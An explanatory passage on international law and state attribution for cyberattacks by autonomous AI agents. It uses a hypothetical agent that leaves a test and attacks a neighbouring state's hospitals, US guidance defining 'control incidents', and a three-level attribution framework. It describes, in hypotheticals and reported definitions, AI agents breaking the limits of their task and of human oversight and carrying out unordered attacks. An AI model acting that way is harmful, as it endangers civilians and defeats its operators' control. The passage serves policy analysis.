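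The excuse can mislead even when no government ordered an attack. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) objects to saying that AI models have "gone rogue" because the phrase draws attention away from people who disabled safeguards or failed to isolate a test. B's foreign minister might truthfully say that nobody had told the agent to attack hospitals, without mentioning that officials had let the company test it on the open internet.

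A government could exploit this. Its intelligence service could tell an agent to disrupt A's public services, give it few limits and let it choose the targets. If the agent then attacked hospitals, nobody would have ordered that specific attack, but the government would have chosen to disrupt public services and accepted the risk. Malik and colleagues point out that a state is still legally responsible in such a case if its own military cyber command runs the agent.

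In October 2026 three American agencies, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, tried to define the cases in which an AI agent really did act without orders. Their voluntary guidance calls these "control incidents". According to Eurasia Review, they are significant actions by highly capable agents that break the limits on their task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or an adversary. B could not properly use the term until somebody had ruled out an order, but the guidance would not stop its foreign minister from using it on the first morning.

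One reply to the excuse is that a state can be responsible, under the duty of due diligence, for failing to prevent harm it did not order. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) argues that international law increasingly relies on effects, causation and foreseeability. It separates factual causation (whether the harm would have happened without the conduct) from legal causation (whether the link between conduct and harm was direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility). After the incidents of 2026, B would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent leaving a test.

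This would let A demand help for the hospitals before deciding whether it believed B. But the law may not give A much leverage. Chatham House (2026) warns of important limits to what international law can do about cyber proxies, even though the duty applies to them.

Choosing the right penalty is also difficult. If negligence is punished far less severely than a deliberate attack, a guilty B will plead negligence, but equal penalties would give an innocent B less reason to admit that the agent came from its territory. A compromise would be to make B pay for the damage in either case but reduce the other consequences if it gave prompt notice and preserved the evidence. A guilty B would still benefit from lying, though less than if there were no penalty for an accident.

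### Separating technical, operational and command attribution

Malik and colleagues replace the single question of who was responsible with three: which state's system acted (technical attribution), who deployed it (operational attribution), and who commanded the deployment (command attribution). Answering one does not settle the others. Their version of technical attribution requires more than Chen and colleagues' does, because it must show that the system was under a state's effective control.

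The table shows how the framework applies to the hospitals, first if B's foreign minister is telling the truth and then if he is lying.

| Level | What a finding against a state requires | If the agent strayed | If B secretly ordered the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Several independent forensic clues that a system under the state's effective control acted | The clues lead to the company | The clues lead to the company |
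| Operational | A record identifying the unit or commander who configured and activated the system | A company record of a routine test | The same record, used as cover |
| Command | An authorising commander who knew or should have known what kind of acts to expect and did not take reasonable steps against unlawful use | No commander in B's government | An officer who gave the order in secret |

A can see that the agent came from the company and perhaps that an engineer started a test. It cannot see whether an officer gave an order, which is the only difference between the two cases.

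A lack of evidence at the command level would not clear B either. Malik and colleagues apply their framework to Stuxnet, NotPetya and Volt Typhoon, a campaign inside American infrastructure that US authorities attribute to China. They find no public record that establishes who deployed or commanded any of the three. A would expect to find the same gap even if B had ordered the attack on the hospitals.

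The framework also assumes that the system belonged to a state, so it has no obvious place for a private company whose agent disobeyed it. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), which scores state operations, similarly takes attribution to a state as given and leaves out three cases in which attribution or the system's autonomy was unresolved. It adds that any standard of attribution would need to bar claims based on classified evidence that the accused state cannot test. Such a bar would protect an innocent B from an accusation it could not answer, but it would also protect a guilty B if A's only proof of the order were an intercepted call that A was unwilling to reveal.

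The three questions could still improve what the governments say on the first day. A could announce that the agent came from a company in B, but that A did not yet know who had authorised the attack. B could confirm where the agent came from without saying that it had authorised the attack. Neither government would have to withdraw its statement if the examiner later found that the attack was an accident.

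Malik and colleagues also propose requiring governments to notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous system for offensive operations that could affect civilian infrastructure. This rule might eventually provide evidence about command. If B had such a law, its committee could say whether it had received a notice about an operation against A. A missing notice would be weak evidence of innocence, because a government planning an illegal attack might break the notification law too. Most countries would also have to change their laws first. Malik and colleagues scored six national oversight bodies, and at most one, the US congressional intelligence committees, could lawfully receive such a notice today, and only for some operations. They found no Chinese institution with a comparable mandate.
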